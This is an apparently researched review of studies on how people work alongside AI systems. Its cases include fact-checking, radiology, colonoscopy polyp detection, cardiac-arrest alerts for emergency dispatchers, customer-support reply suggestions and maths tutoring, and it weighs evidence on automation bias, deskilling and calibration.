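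The forecast involved no new participants, so it assumes that people would respond to Sol's "60%" as they responded to GPT-4o's in 2024. The researchers also checked 20 of Sol's apparent mistakes and traced 12 to wrong or ambiguous labels in the answer key, so Sol's true accuracy is probably higher than its score.

### Radiologists next to AI

Professionals were not much better than amateurs at combining their judgement with the AI's. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment, first published in 2023, in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. They worked with or without AI predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history, which the AI never saw. Five experienced chest specialists supplied the reference diagnoses.

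The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions slowed the radiologists slightly and moved their estimates closer to the AI's, but didn't improve their accuracy on average. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and hurt when its prediction was uncertain. The clinical history did reduce their average error, by 4%, so the radiologists had something to add.

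Radiologists made a different mistake from the fact-checkers. They gave the AI's evidence a weight of only 0.26 and their own 0.88. They also treated the two as independent, although both came largely from the same image. The researchers suggest that professionals may know their own ability but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to it. Neither experiment tested that explanation.

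In the radiology experiment, Agarwal and colleagues then calculated the best assignment of cases for one condition, clouding of the lungs. If missing the condition is harmful enough, people should take part in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. The reduction in human work may be smaller in a real clinic because the calculation treats each condition separately. Someone must still open the image if the AI's prediction is confident for the lungs but uncertain for the heart. The researchers also leave open whether the result applies to generative AI, which can give reasons as well as a probability.

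One of them, Pranav Rajpurkar, later argued for separate roles in an editorial with the physician Eric Topol. According to RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, they propose dividing cases by complexity, having the AI prepare material before the radiologist reads, or having it draft the report afterwards. They expect hospitals to combine these arrangements through repeated interaction rather than follow one fixed sequence.

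### When the AI's confidence is wrong

Selective automation works only if the AI is calibrated, meaning that when it rates claims as 95% likely to be true, about 95% of them are. Agarwal and colleagues calibrated GPT-4o by sorting its raw scores into 200 groups and replacing each score with the share of true statements in its group. This method requires thousands of claims with known answers, which a newsroom checking this week's rumours doesn't have.

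In the invented example, suppose the AI is right about only 75% of the 60 claims it is confident about. Dividing the work then gets 45 + 28 = 73 claims right, fewer than the 76 that people would get right alone. Nobody looks at those 60 claims again, so the newsroom would have to check a random sample of them to notice the problem.

Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, work out how much checking is enough. One AI component answers a question, another scores the answer, and the system releases answers that score above a threshold. Experts first judge a sample of the answers it would release, and a threshold can be used only if it passes a statistical test for an acceptably low error rate. For a single threshold and a 5% limit, 59 sampled answers without a mistake are enough for 95% confidence, because a system with a 5% error rate would produce such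 a run less than 5% of the time ($0.95^{59} \approx 0.048$). One mistake in the sample raises the required number to 93, and testing several thresholds at once also requires a larger sample.

On questions about financial reports, the share of tasks the system could release without review rose from 2.50% to 24.17% as expert judgements accumulated, with an error rate of around 1.20%. Relying only on consistently high scores either exceeded the 5% error limit or automated at most 1.30% of tasks. But people still had to review about three-quarters of the tasks, and the guarantee applies only while the AI and the kind of task stay the same.

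### People who see only the hard cases

A person who receives only uncertain claims gets less practice, and none on the easy ones. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) connects this to the "paradox of automation", which Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: people who handle only the exceptions lose the routine experience they need to handle them well. In the newsroom, if people's accuracy on the 40 hard claims fell from 70% to 60%, the division would score 57 + 24 = 81, no better than the AI alone. The fact-checking experiment was too short to detect such a decline, since the median participant in the first stage finished in 44 minutes.

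The newsroom could give some easy claims back to people, but *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) points out that keeping a person involved where the AI is better lowers output now, even as it builds skill. If people are 80% accurate and the AI is 95% accurate, each returned claim results in an average of 0.15 fewer correct answers. The newsroom could avoid this loss by mixing some easy claims into people's queues without marking them, keeping the AI's verdict, and showing people the right answer later where it's known. This takes only their time and also provides the random check on the AI's confidence.

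### What the other side can't see

Whoever hands over a case may not know what the receiver knows. Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Algorithmic Delegates*, study this problem in the opposite direction, with a person deciding whether to hand a case to an AI that then acts without review. One of their examples involves a shopping agent. Suppose that the person knows what kind of purchase she is making but not the state of the market, while the agent knows the market but not the purchase. Their numerical grid can then stand for the highest price worth paying:

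| | Market 1 | Market 2 | Market 3 | Market 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase A | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Purchase B | 0 | 8 | 40 | 0 |
| Purchase C | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Purchase D | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |

The person can handle purchase C perfectly by always paying up to 40. For the others, her best guess is the row's average of 12, which is often far off. If the designer trains the agent on all four purchases, it uses the column averages of 14, 12, 40 and 10. The person keeps C and hands over the rest, and the team's average squared error is 54.5. If the designer leaves C out of the training, the agent uses about 5.3, 2.7, 40 and 0, and the team's error falls to 5.3.

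On its own, the second agent is worse than the first, with an error of about 268 compared with 202, because it is badly wrong about C, but this doesn't matter as long as nobody gives it C. Greenwood and colleagues prove that finding the best agent for a team is computationally hard in general. Repeatedly retraining the agent on the cases people hand over often works well but can end with an inferior design.

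The model assumes that the person knows whether she or the AI does better on each kind of purchase. Even then, she has to treat all purchases of one kind alike, so she delegates some that she should have kept. In selective automation, the AI can likewise keep claims that it should have passed to a person. If many websites repeat a wrong founding date for a village club, the AI may confirm it with 95% confidence, and a fact-checker who grew up in the village never receives the claim.

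People's accuracy can also depend on what they know about the hand-off. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) used wildlife conservation data and found that people were significantly more accurate when they knew that the AI had deferred to them but couldn't see its prediction. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), withholding unreliable predictions partly protected clinicians from the AI's errors, but those who learned that it had abstained missed more cases that needed action, possibly because they took the abstention as a sign that nothing was wrong.

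### One verdict leaves little to discuss

The fact-checkers received one number and returned one verdict, so live exchange had little chance to help. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that the system could reach 75.3% by asking people for their probabilities and combining them optimally with the AI's, compared with 74.9% for the best policy they tested. That is strong evidence against collecting one more number from each person, but it doesn't rule out benefits from a conversation. Participants couldn't show GPT-4o a good source they had found, and GPT-4o couldn't tell them which part of a statement was doubtful. A true-or-false statement is also complete before anyone starts work, unlike a web page under construction.

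The AI could also give the person a few facts about each claim, which may be more useful than a probability. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) studies an algorithm that picks out facts about each case and leaves the judgement to the person. For a claim about a club's founding date and membership, such an algorithm might highlight the date because that is the surprising part. In a simulation with data on about 1,500 homes, choosing up to ten facts to suit each home cut the error by more than half compared with always showing the same ones. The error was also lower than with all 43 facts, because extra facts can mislead someone who doesn't combine them correctly. The simulated readers followed a fixed rule for updating their beliefs, so the result still needs to be tested with people.

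## Colonoscopy with AI marks on the live video

A doctor who uses AI during a colonoscopy gets its advice while she is still looking, so she can't form her own view first, as a fact-checker can before seeing the AI's probability for a claim. She pushes a flexible camera to the far end of the large bowel, then withdraws it slowly, inspecting the wall on a screen and removing suspicious growths while the software draws boxes around possible polyps. Each view is gone once the camera moves on, so she would have to examine the patient twice to read everything unaided and then again with the marks. A radiologist can do both with a single CT scan.

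As in concurrent reading, the doctor records no provisional answer, so researchers have to compare patients examined with and without AI. The software can mark only what the camera shows. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, distinguish polyps that never appear on the screen from polyps that appear but go unrecognised. The software's boxes help the doctor recognise polyps on the screen, but she still has to look behind the bowel's folds to find the others.

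### Adenoma detection rate

An adenoma is a benign growth that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of her colonoscopies in which she finds at least one. The rate stands in for accuracy because nobody knows how many adenomas she missed. According to Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, each additional percentage point in the rate is associated with a 3% lower risk of bowel cancer after the examination.

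The rate depends partly on the patients, since men and older people have more adenomas. It also doesn't count any adenomas after the first in each patient. Suppose two doctors each find adenomas in 30 of 100 patients, but one finds a single adenoma in each of the 30 and the other finds three in each. Both have a rate of 30%, although the second doctor found 90 adenomas and the first only 30. Puig and Pellisé (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, call this the "one-and-done" problem and point to the average number of adenomas per colonoscopy as a useful second measure.

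### What the software adds while it is on

In most randomised trials, doctors found adenomas in more patients with AI than without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes two of the best-known trials. Repici and colleagues measured a detection rate of 54.8% with AI and 40.4% without it among 685 patients, and Wang and colleagues measured 29.1% and 20.3% among 1,058. Zhang and colleagues summarise a meta-analysis of 28 trials that found an average relative increase of 20%, which would raise a doctor's detection rate from 30% to 36%. In trials that examined each patient twice in a row and counted adenomas found only the second time as missed, AI reduced the share of missed adenomas by 55%.

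Most of the additional adenomas are very small. In Wang's trial, doctors found 185 adenomas under 5 millimetres with AI and 102 without. They also found 77 larger ones with AI and 58 without, a difference that could be due to chance. The evidence is weakest for advanced adenomas, the large or abnormally structured ones that are most likely to become cancer. Puig and Pellisé discuss two randomised trials in people whose stool test had found blood. AI did not increase the number of advanced adenomas found in either trial, perhaps because the doctors were already finding most of them.

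The software adds little time, about nine seconds per withdrawal in the 28-trial analysis. Unnecessary treatment is a bigger drawback. Doctors using AI removed 39% more hyperplastic polyps, which are mostly harmless. Each removal carries a small risk and needs laboratory work. Finding more tiny adenomas also means calling more people back for repeat examinations. Some of the unnecessary removals may reflect over-reliance, but researchers can't tell which without the doctors' provisional answers.

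If each extra point in the detection rate lowered cancer risk by 3%, a gain of 8 points would reduce the risk by more than a fifth, but the software may not achieve this. The 3% figure comes from the link between doctors' ordinary detection rates and their patients' later cancers. A doctor with a high rate is probably thorough in general and finds the dangerous growths too, whereas software that mainly adds tiny adenomas could raise the rate without giving the same protection. The review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* notes that no randomised trial has yet shown fewer cancers or deaths. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy recommends the software only weakly, for similar reasons.

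### Smaller effects in routine practice

Outside conventional trials, the benefit has often been smaller. Orzeszko and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of non-randomised studies that found no significant difference in detection. They also mention a busy centre where the detection rate fell after it introduced the software. At another centre, doctors could choose when to use the software. They used it in 52.1% of procedures, and their detection rate didn't improve.

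One likely reason for the gap is that doctors in routine practice can leave the software off. They may also pay less attention to the boxes after months of false alarms. In trials, doctors know when the AI is on and that someone is measuring the result, which could make them use it more carefully than usual. The routine studies also didn't assign patients randomly, so the patients examined with AI may have had fewer adenomas to begin with.

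Some large studies outside specialist centres do show a benefit. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap* mentions a large trial in everyday practice that assigned whole groups at random, and the gain persisted. GI & Hepatology News' *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (2026) reports a higher detection rate for 2022–2025 than for 2015–2019 in records from dozens of health systems. That comparison is weaker evidence about AI, because equipment, training and the mix of patients can also change between the two periods.

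### Unaided detection at four Polish centres

Doctors who get used to the boxes may find fewer polyps when the boxes are absent. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this effect at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a trial. The software switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared procedures done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 procedures under the new arrangement. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

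Endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 unassisted procedures (28.4%) before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The cause is much less certain, because other things changed at about the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Their total number of procedures, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have hurried, which the researchers could not check without withdrawal times. They also had no comparison centres that worked without AI over the same months.

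The recorded differences between patients explain little of the fall in the detection rate. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones. For age alone to produce a six-point fall, the share of older patients would have had to drop by about 29 percentage points, but the median age fell only from 62 to 59. The share of men rose, which should have raised the detection rate. Adjusting for age, sex and warning symptoms barely changed the estimate. But adjustment cannot correct for unrecorded differences, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients.

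In the second period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the 734 patients examined with the software on. That is about 3 points more than on days without it, but about 3 points less than the same doctors had found before they had AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of AI because exposure to it had lowered detection in the unassisted group. Such overstatement could also help to explain the weaker results in routine practice. But if the second period's patients had fewer adenomas, detection would have been lower both with and without AI, even if no doctor had lost any skill. That would explain the low rate with the software on more easily than a loss of skill would, although the shortfall against the first period could be chance.

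In a reply printed beside van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues' letter *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues described their work as generating a hypothesis rather than settling one. That seems right, because the fall is large enough to take seriously, but a convincing test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, then measure how both groups perform without it.

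### Before, during and after AI in Norway

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Seven were inexperienced, having done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies, and six had done more than 1,000.

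With AI, the inexperienced doctors' detection rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5%. The experienced doctors' rate did not change significantly (28.3% before, 26.7% with AI). The table compares unaided detection before and after exposure to AI in both countries. An odds ratio below 1 means detection fell.

| | Budzyń and colleagues, experienced | Pedersen and colleagues, experienced | Pedersen and colleagues, inexperienced |
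|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as detection | At least one adenoma of any size | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| When the later unaided work took place | Between days with AI | After AI had been removed | After AI had been removed |
| Unaided rate before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| Unaided rate afterwards | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |
| Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | 0.69 (0.53–0.89) | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |

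Most of the rise to 36.3% reflects which doctors did the procedures, rather than lasting learning. Three of the inexperienced doctors, who had all started with below-average rates, performed only 14, 17 and 25 procedures in the third phase. If every doctor had kept the same rate as in the first phase, the group's rate would still have risen to 35.8%. The odds ratio of 1.03 is a better measure of lasting learning because it allows for differences between doctors. Keeping each doctor's first-phase rate gives 32.5% for the second phase, well below the actual 39.5%, so the mix of doctors doesn't explain the gain with AI on.

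The lack of a significant finding also does not rule out deskilling, because at the lower end of the confidence interval, the experienced doctors' rate would have fallen from 28.3% to about 23%. The Polish estimate of 0.69 lies just outside their interval, but the Polish interval extends up to 0.89, so both results are compatible with a modest decline.

The Norwegian study could also have missed a decline because of what it measured. Norway's national registry records only polyps that doctors judge by eye to be at least 5 millimetres, which excludes the tiny adenomas that account for most of the extra detections with AI. If doctors had become worse only at spotting those, the Polish study would have detected the decline but the Norwegian study wouldn't. The Polish results are consistent with this, since the number of advanced adenomas per procedure stayed at about 0.06.

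The studies also differ in timing. The Polish doctors worked unaided on days between their AI days, while the Norwegians had stopped using AI altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary and fade after doctors stop using the software. If so, the Polish result is more relevant than the Norwegian one to a hospital whose system fails for an afternoon.

All the Norwegian doctors also went through the phases in the same order. Inexperienced doctors usually improve with practice, and the average third-phase procedure took place 17 months after the average first-phase one, so ordinary learning could have offset a loss caused by AI. Third-phase patients were older and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease, which should also have raised detection. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues has the same problem. Doctors' unaided detection did not decline after AI was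 introduced, and the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* called this a reassuring signal, but the doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years.

It is unclear which endoscopists benefit while the software is on. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* describes a Danish trial of 795 patients that used the same brand of software as the Norwegian study and the same threshold of 1,000 colonoscopies to separate experts from non-experts. The adenoma detection rate rose significantly among experts, from 47.3% to 59.9%, but not among non-experts. The Danish researchers counted adenomas of every size, which may explain part of the contrast with the Norwegian study.

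### Trainees taught with AI

Doctors who learn with the boxes from the start might never develop the unaided skill that doctors trained without them could lose. Orzeszko and colleagues compared three doctors who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it. Each had completed at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. They examined the first 1,000 procedures that each doctor then performed independently without AI.

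The AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. They also found sessile lesions, which are flat and easy to overlook, in 12.5% of patients, compared with 7.1%. They seemed to take about a minute longer to withdraw the scope, though 38% of the withdrawal times were missing. Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that the doctors learned to inspect the bowel more carefully because they saw frequent alerts during training.

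Live AI marks could plausibly teach a trainee. A box shows her a polyp she would have passed over, and the laboratory later reports whether it was an adenoma. She gets this outcome feedback on everything she removes, but not on polyps that both she and the software miss.

Six doctors are too few to establish the effect, however many patients they examined. Trainees' detection rates vary widely, from 14% to 36% in research that Orzeszko and colleagues cite, and these six were not randomly assigned. Even if all three AI-trained doctors had outperformed all three others, that ranking would occur by chance one time in 20. A meta-analysis, *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, combined five randomised trials with 3,158 patients and found that detection was higher while the AI was on. It identifies performance without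 AI, after training with it, as the priority for future research.

### Where doctors look

The usual explanation for deskilling in colonoscopy is that doctors stop searching and wait for the AI to draw a box. Most of the direct evidence comes from *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time* (Troya, Fitting and colleagues, 2022). The researchers tracked the gaze of 21 people as they watched 29 short colonoscopy clips, once with boxes and once without. Seventeen clips contained a polyp, and the other 12 contained only false alarms.

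Viewers' eyes travelled a median of 233 centimetres per clip with the AI's boxes and 249 without them, a reduction of about 6%. In the clips without polyps, where viewers should have kept searching, the reduction was about 11%. Viewers also mistook normal bowel for a polyp in six clips with the boxes, compared with four without them, which suggests some over-reliance.

The software marked polyps after a median of 1.16 seconds, yet viewers took 2.90 seconds to respond with the boxes and 2.97 without them. These results fit poorly with Troya and colleagues' presumption that the viewers were waiting for a box, since people who were simply waiting should have become faster. The viewers may instead have spent the time they saved checking whether each box was right. Viewers found a median of 16 of the 17 polyps with or without the boxes.

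Shorter eye movements aren't necessarily worse. Ishibashi, Okusa and colleagues (2025), in *Eye movement patterns associated with colorectal adenoma detection*, tracked five experts during 158 live colonoscopies without AI marks. In procedures where the experts found an adenoma, their eyes moved less between measurements, even after the researchers excluded the time spent examining polyps. They also spent more time looking at the bottom edge of the screen (13.7% compared with 9.6%). Slow, careful inspection and passive waiting could both shorten eye movements, so length alone can't distinguish them.

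The clip experiment is also limited as an explanation for the Polish result because it only compared viewing with and without boxes, whereas deskilling requires the narrower search to persist after the boxes are gone. The viewers also didn't have to steer a camera. Researchers have started to collect gaze data from live procedures, including 80 video segments in *Eye-tracking dataset of endoscopist-AI teaming during colonoscopy*, but existing evidence doesn't show that AI leaves doctors with a lasting habit of searching less.

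Van de Sande and colleagues propose a more favourable possibility, which they call skill reallocation. A doctor who trusts the software to watch each frame might give more attention to exposing hidden parts of the bowel wall. Her detection without the software could then decline even as her work with it improved. To test this, researchers would need to measure how much of the wall doctors expose with and without the software, which neither the Polish nor the Norwegian study did.

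Directing doctors' gaze can change what they find. GI & Hepatology News' *Peripheral gaze guidance improves adenoma detection rate* reports a randomised trial in which an eye tracker on the monitor followed 18 doctors' gaze and guided it towards the edges of the screen. The adenoma detection rate was 53.3% with guidance and 39.2% without, although detection of advanced adenomas was similar. The guidance was also live feedback, but it directed the doctors' search without pointing out polyps, so they still had to practise recognising each one themselves.

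## Live prompts during emergency calls, customer support and tutoring

A person who gets a prompt during a conversation has to judge it while listening or typing, because someone else is waiting for an answer. A doctor doing a colonoscopy can hold the camera still while she decides whether a box marks a real polyp. Four field studies tested live prompts in conversations, one with emergency dispatchers, two with customer-support agents and one with maths tutors. The dispatchers gained little or nothing, but the support agents and tutors improved, and the less skilled among them improved the most.

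### Cardiac-arrest alerts in Copenhagen

In a cardiac arrest the heart stops pumping blood, and the patient needs chest compressions within minutes. The dispatcher has to work out what has happened from a bystander's description. Copenhagen's emergency service used software that monitored calls and recalculated the probability of an arrest every second. When the probability passed a threshold, an alert appeared on the dispatcher's main screen. *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022) reports that the dispatcher then had to ask again whether the patient was conscious and breathing, and could dismiss the alert if it seemed false.

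Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested the alerts from September 2018 to December 2019. They randomised calls rather than dispatchers. Each time the software suspected an arrest, chance determined whether it showed the alert or suppressed it. This happened in 5,242 calls. The researchers then used a national registry to find the real arrests and left out calls where, for example, someone had already started chest compressions. That left 654 calls:

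| | Alert shown (318 calls) | Alert suppressed (336 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests the dispatcher recognised | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time until the software suspected an arrest | 83 seconds | 80 seconds |
| Average time until the dispatcher recognised it | 103 seconds | 102 seconds |
| Calls in which the dispatcher gave instructions for chest compressions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

All these differences could be due to chance. Dispatchers did not record provisional answers, but the software logged the alerts it suppressed, so the second column shows how dispatchers handled the same kind of call without an alert.

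### Why the alerts changed so little

The software flagged 85.0% of the 1,110 cardiac arrests in the 169,049 calls it processed, while dispatchers recognised 77.5%. But in the trial, dispatchers who saw no alerts still recognised 90.5% of the arrests the software flagged. Following every alert could therefore have raised recognition of these arrests by only 9.5 percentage points, slightly less than the 10-point difference the researchers had used to plan the trial's size. A rough confidence interval for the actual difference runs from 2 points worse to 7 points better, so the alerts may have helped a little.

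The alerts also came only about 20 seconds before the dispatcher would have recognised the arrest anyway. If survival falls by about 10% for each minute without chest compressions, as The Ottawa Hospital's *Can AI help 9-1-1 telecommunicators save lives by detecting more cardiac arrests?* states, starting them 20 seconds sooner would prevent a fall of around 3%. That would be useful, but the dispatcher can easily use up the 20 seconds noticing the alert, interrupting the caller and repeating her question. The caller may also repeat a misleading answer. About a quarter of people in cardiac arrest gasp or gurgle, which a bystander can mistake for breathing, and the hospital attributes up to half of missed arrests to these sounds.

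Arrests are so rare that most alerts were also false, even though the software wrongly flagged only 2.6% of calls without an arrest. In 10,000 calls there are about 66 arrests, of which the software catches 56. It also flags 2.6% of the other 9,934 calls, or 258, so only 56 of its 314 alerts (18%) are correct. For half of its alerts to be correct, the software would have to catch the same arrests with a false-alarm rate below 0.6%.

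Alert fatigue is the tendency to respond less to alerts after seeing many of them, especially when most are false. The software showed dispatchers only 2,581 alerts in 16 months, or about five a day for the whole centre, so distrust of an alarm that was usually wrong seems more likely to explain their response than exhaustion from constant interruptions. To separate the two, researchers would have to check whether dispatchers heeded fewer alerts as the months passed.

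Amann and colleagues, who included two of the trial's researchers, also suspected a lack of trust. The alert didn't show which words had triggered it or how confident the software was, so dispatchers had little basis for telling a good alert from a bad one. Adding an explanation might not help. The paper cites evidence that explanations can make wrong predictions harder to spot because users have more to process, and a dispatcher on an emergency call has very little time to read.

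The dispatchers may have been right to ignore most alerts, since most were false. Still, they missed 22 arrests with the alert in front of them, which is under-reliance. If dispatchers had seen and obeyed every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more arrests. They would also have sent 1,519 more ambulances at the highest priority, an increase of 2.7%, or about 28 for each additional arrest recognised. Many services would probably accept these extra dispatches for a condition that kills so quickly, though sending an ambulance to a false alarm can delay help for someone else. By Horvitz's rule for when to interrupt, an alert that is right 18% of the time is worth giving if a true alert does at least 4.6 times as much good as a false one does harm.

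The trial could have missed some benefit from the alerts. The same dispatchers handled calls with and without alerts, so anything they learned from the alerts would also have improved their work on the other calls. Blomberg and colleagues also concede that they should have given dispatchers more training.

Later research hasn't settled whether AI support improves emergency call-taking. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) covers 18 studies published between January 2021 and August 2026. Only two were randomised trials, and they showed no consistent improvement. A planned Canadian study will give call-takers AI support during some periods but not others. Its software displays the likelihood of a cardiac arrest and the reasons for that estimate, which the Copenhagen software did not. The study's lead researcher, quoted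 by The Ottawa Hospital, hopes to save 2,000 lives a year, but that figure comes from early testing, and the Copenhagen software had also done well before its trial.

AI can now give instructions on such a call as well as raise an alarm. UC San Diego's *AI Powered CPR Coach Outperforms 911 Dispatchers in Guiding Bystander Resuscitation* describes ChatCPR, which guides bystanders through chest compressions. Researchers compared its instructions with those that dispatchers had given on real recorded calls, and ChatCPR's were better. Because the comparison used recordings, it didn't test whether a frightened bystander would follow ChatCPR's instructions.

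### Suggested replies in customer support

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 agents who used typed chat to answer small businesses' questions about a company's software. A conversation took about 40 minutes. An assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, followed the chat and showed the agent suggested replies and links to technical documents. The agent could send, edit or ignore the suggestions.

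The company introduced the assistant gradually, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, because only two trainers ran the three-hour introductory sessions and the budget limited the number of users. About 5% of a typical team had access in October 2020, and about 70% did by January 2021, so the researchers could compare the change in an agent's work after she got the assistant with the change among colleagues who were still waiting. Managers chose who went first, which could have biased the results. But the effects on chat speed were almost the same when the researchers used the date an agent's team first got access, and a small randomised pilot gave similar results.

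With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour. The least skilled fifth resolved 36% more, while the most skilled fifth didn't improve significantly, and their customer satisfaction and the share of problems they solved fell slightly. Agents in their first month resolved 0.7 more problems per hour, but those with more than a year's experience didn't improve. New agents reached 2.5 resolutions per hour after two months with the assistant, compared with eight to ten months without it.

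This is probably because the assistant had learned from past chats, with extra weight on those of the best agents. Its suggestions gave beginners phrasing and diagnostic questions that good agents used, while the best agents mostly saw suggestions that matched what they already did.

### Adherence and outages

Agents followed 38% of suggestions on average. Productivity rose by about 10% among the fifth of agents who followed the fewest suggestions in their first month, and by nearly 25% among the fifth who followed the most. The third of agents who were least willing to follow suggestions at first started below 20%, but their rate had risen by more than half by the fifth month. Agents with over a year's experience started at 30% and caught up with newer colleagues in about five months.

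The most skilled agents increased their adherence as quickly as everyone else, even though the quality of their conversations had slipped a little. Rising adherence therefore doesn't necessarily mean that agents had learned the suggestions were good. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that some of these skilled agents over-relied on the assistant, since accepting an adequate reply takes less effort than writing a better one. Over-reliance could also make later versions of the assistant worse, because they are trained on the best agents' chats, but the researchers found no sign of the model getting worse during the study.

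Technical failures occasionally cut off the suggestions for minutes to hours, which made it possible to test whether agents had learned anything or had only copied them. If agents had only been copying, they should have returned to their old speed during an outage. If they had lost skill, they should have become slower than they were before they had the assistant.

During outages, agents' chats were 15–25% shorter than before they had the assistant. The improvement grew with exposure, so agents who lost the suggestions after one month were barely faster than before they had them, while those who lost them after three months were clearly faster. It appeared among agents who had followed many suggestions from the start but not among those who had mostly ignored them. The agents seem to have learned from the suggestions, whereas Polish doctors had lower detection rates on days without colonoscopy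 software. People may learn more from a suggested reply than from a box drawn on a colonoscopy image, because the agent reads a complete example of what to write and then sees how the customer responds.

The evidence is still fairly weak. Outages were rare, and the researchers knew only how long each chat lasted, not whether the agent solved the problem. Keen agents may both follow more suggestions and learn faster anyway. The size of the effect is also odd, because chats were only 10–15% shorter than before when the assistant was working. Taken literally, the figures imply that agents were faster during outages than with the assistant. Noise or easier chats during outages seem more likely explanations.

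### A randomised test at Alibaba

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, which gave an AI assistant to a randomly chosen group of about half of 5,940 support agents for four weeks in early 2024. All the agents had less than a year's experience. The assistant drafted a diagnosis and a proposed solution at the start of each chat, and agents used its drafts in about a fifth of chats.

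Agents with access to the assistant identified the customer's problem 8.2% faster, but whole chats were only 1.1% shorter. Customers' ratings rose by 0.04 on a five-point scale. Normally, 38% of customers came back with the same problem within three days, and this share did not detectably change. Ni and colleagues point out that the assistant couldn't change Alibaba's rules about refunds and exchanges, so it could improve the conversation without improving what the customer got.

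Ratings rose by 0.81 points for agents who had been in the lowest-rated fifth and fell by 0.28 points for those who had been in the highest. Customers of the top agents also came back slightly more often. Some of the difference in ratings could be regression to the mean, since agents who have an unusually good month tend to do less well in the next, but comparing top agents with and without the assistant should remove most of that effect.

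Over-reliance probably doesn't explain the top agents' decline, because they used the assistant less than anyone else. The researchers attribute the decline to disruption. Agents handled between two and three chats at once, and top agents who used the assistant spent longer away from each customer and replied more slowly in the later stages of the chat, when it was no longer making suggestions. About half the time they left a chat, they went to one that was just beginning. After a quick start with one customer, they were apparently tempted to begin with another, which left the first waiting. This explanation is tentative, since the researchers didn't control when agents switched and the estimated increase in time away might be due to chance.

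The prompts also led customers to write shorter messages, upload fewer pictures and more often just agree. This is convenient if the agent has diagnosed the problem correctly, but it gives her less information to correct a wrong diagnosis. Still, the unchanged rate of repeat contacts suggests that this did little harm on average.

### Tutor CoPilot

In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) at Stanford University tested prompts that appeared only on request. The study involved 783 tutors who taught maths by text chat to 1,013 pupils, mostly aged about 8 to 12, in a school district in the southern United States. Half the tutors had a button that sent the last ten messages and the lesson topic to GPT-4. The model returned three possible replies, each based on a different teaching strategy, such as giving a hint or simplifying the question. The tutor could edit a reply, ask for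 a new one or choose another strategy.

The researchers randomly chose which tutors got the button. Pupils got whichever tutor was free, so a child might have a tutor with the button one day and one without it the next. Each session ended with a short test that the tutor couldn't help with. Pupils passed in 66% of sessions when the tutor had the button and 62% when the tutor didn't. With the lowest-rated third of tutors, the button raised the pass rate from 56% to 65%, which brought their pupils level with those of higher-rated tutors who had no button. With the least experienced third, the rate rose from 61% to 68%.

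The larger gain for weaker tutors is plausible but less certain than the overall gain. When the researchers tested directly whether the benefit shrank as a tutor's rating rose, the result could have been due to chance.

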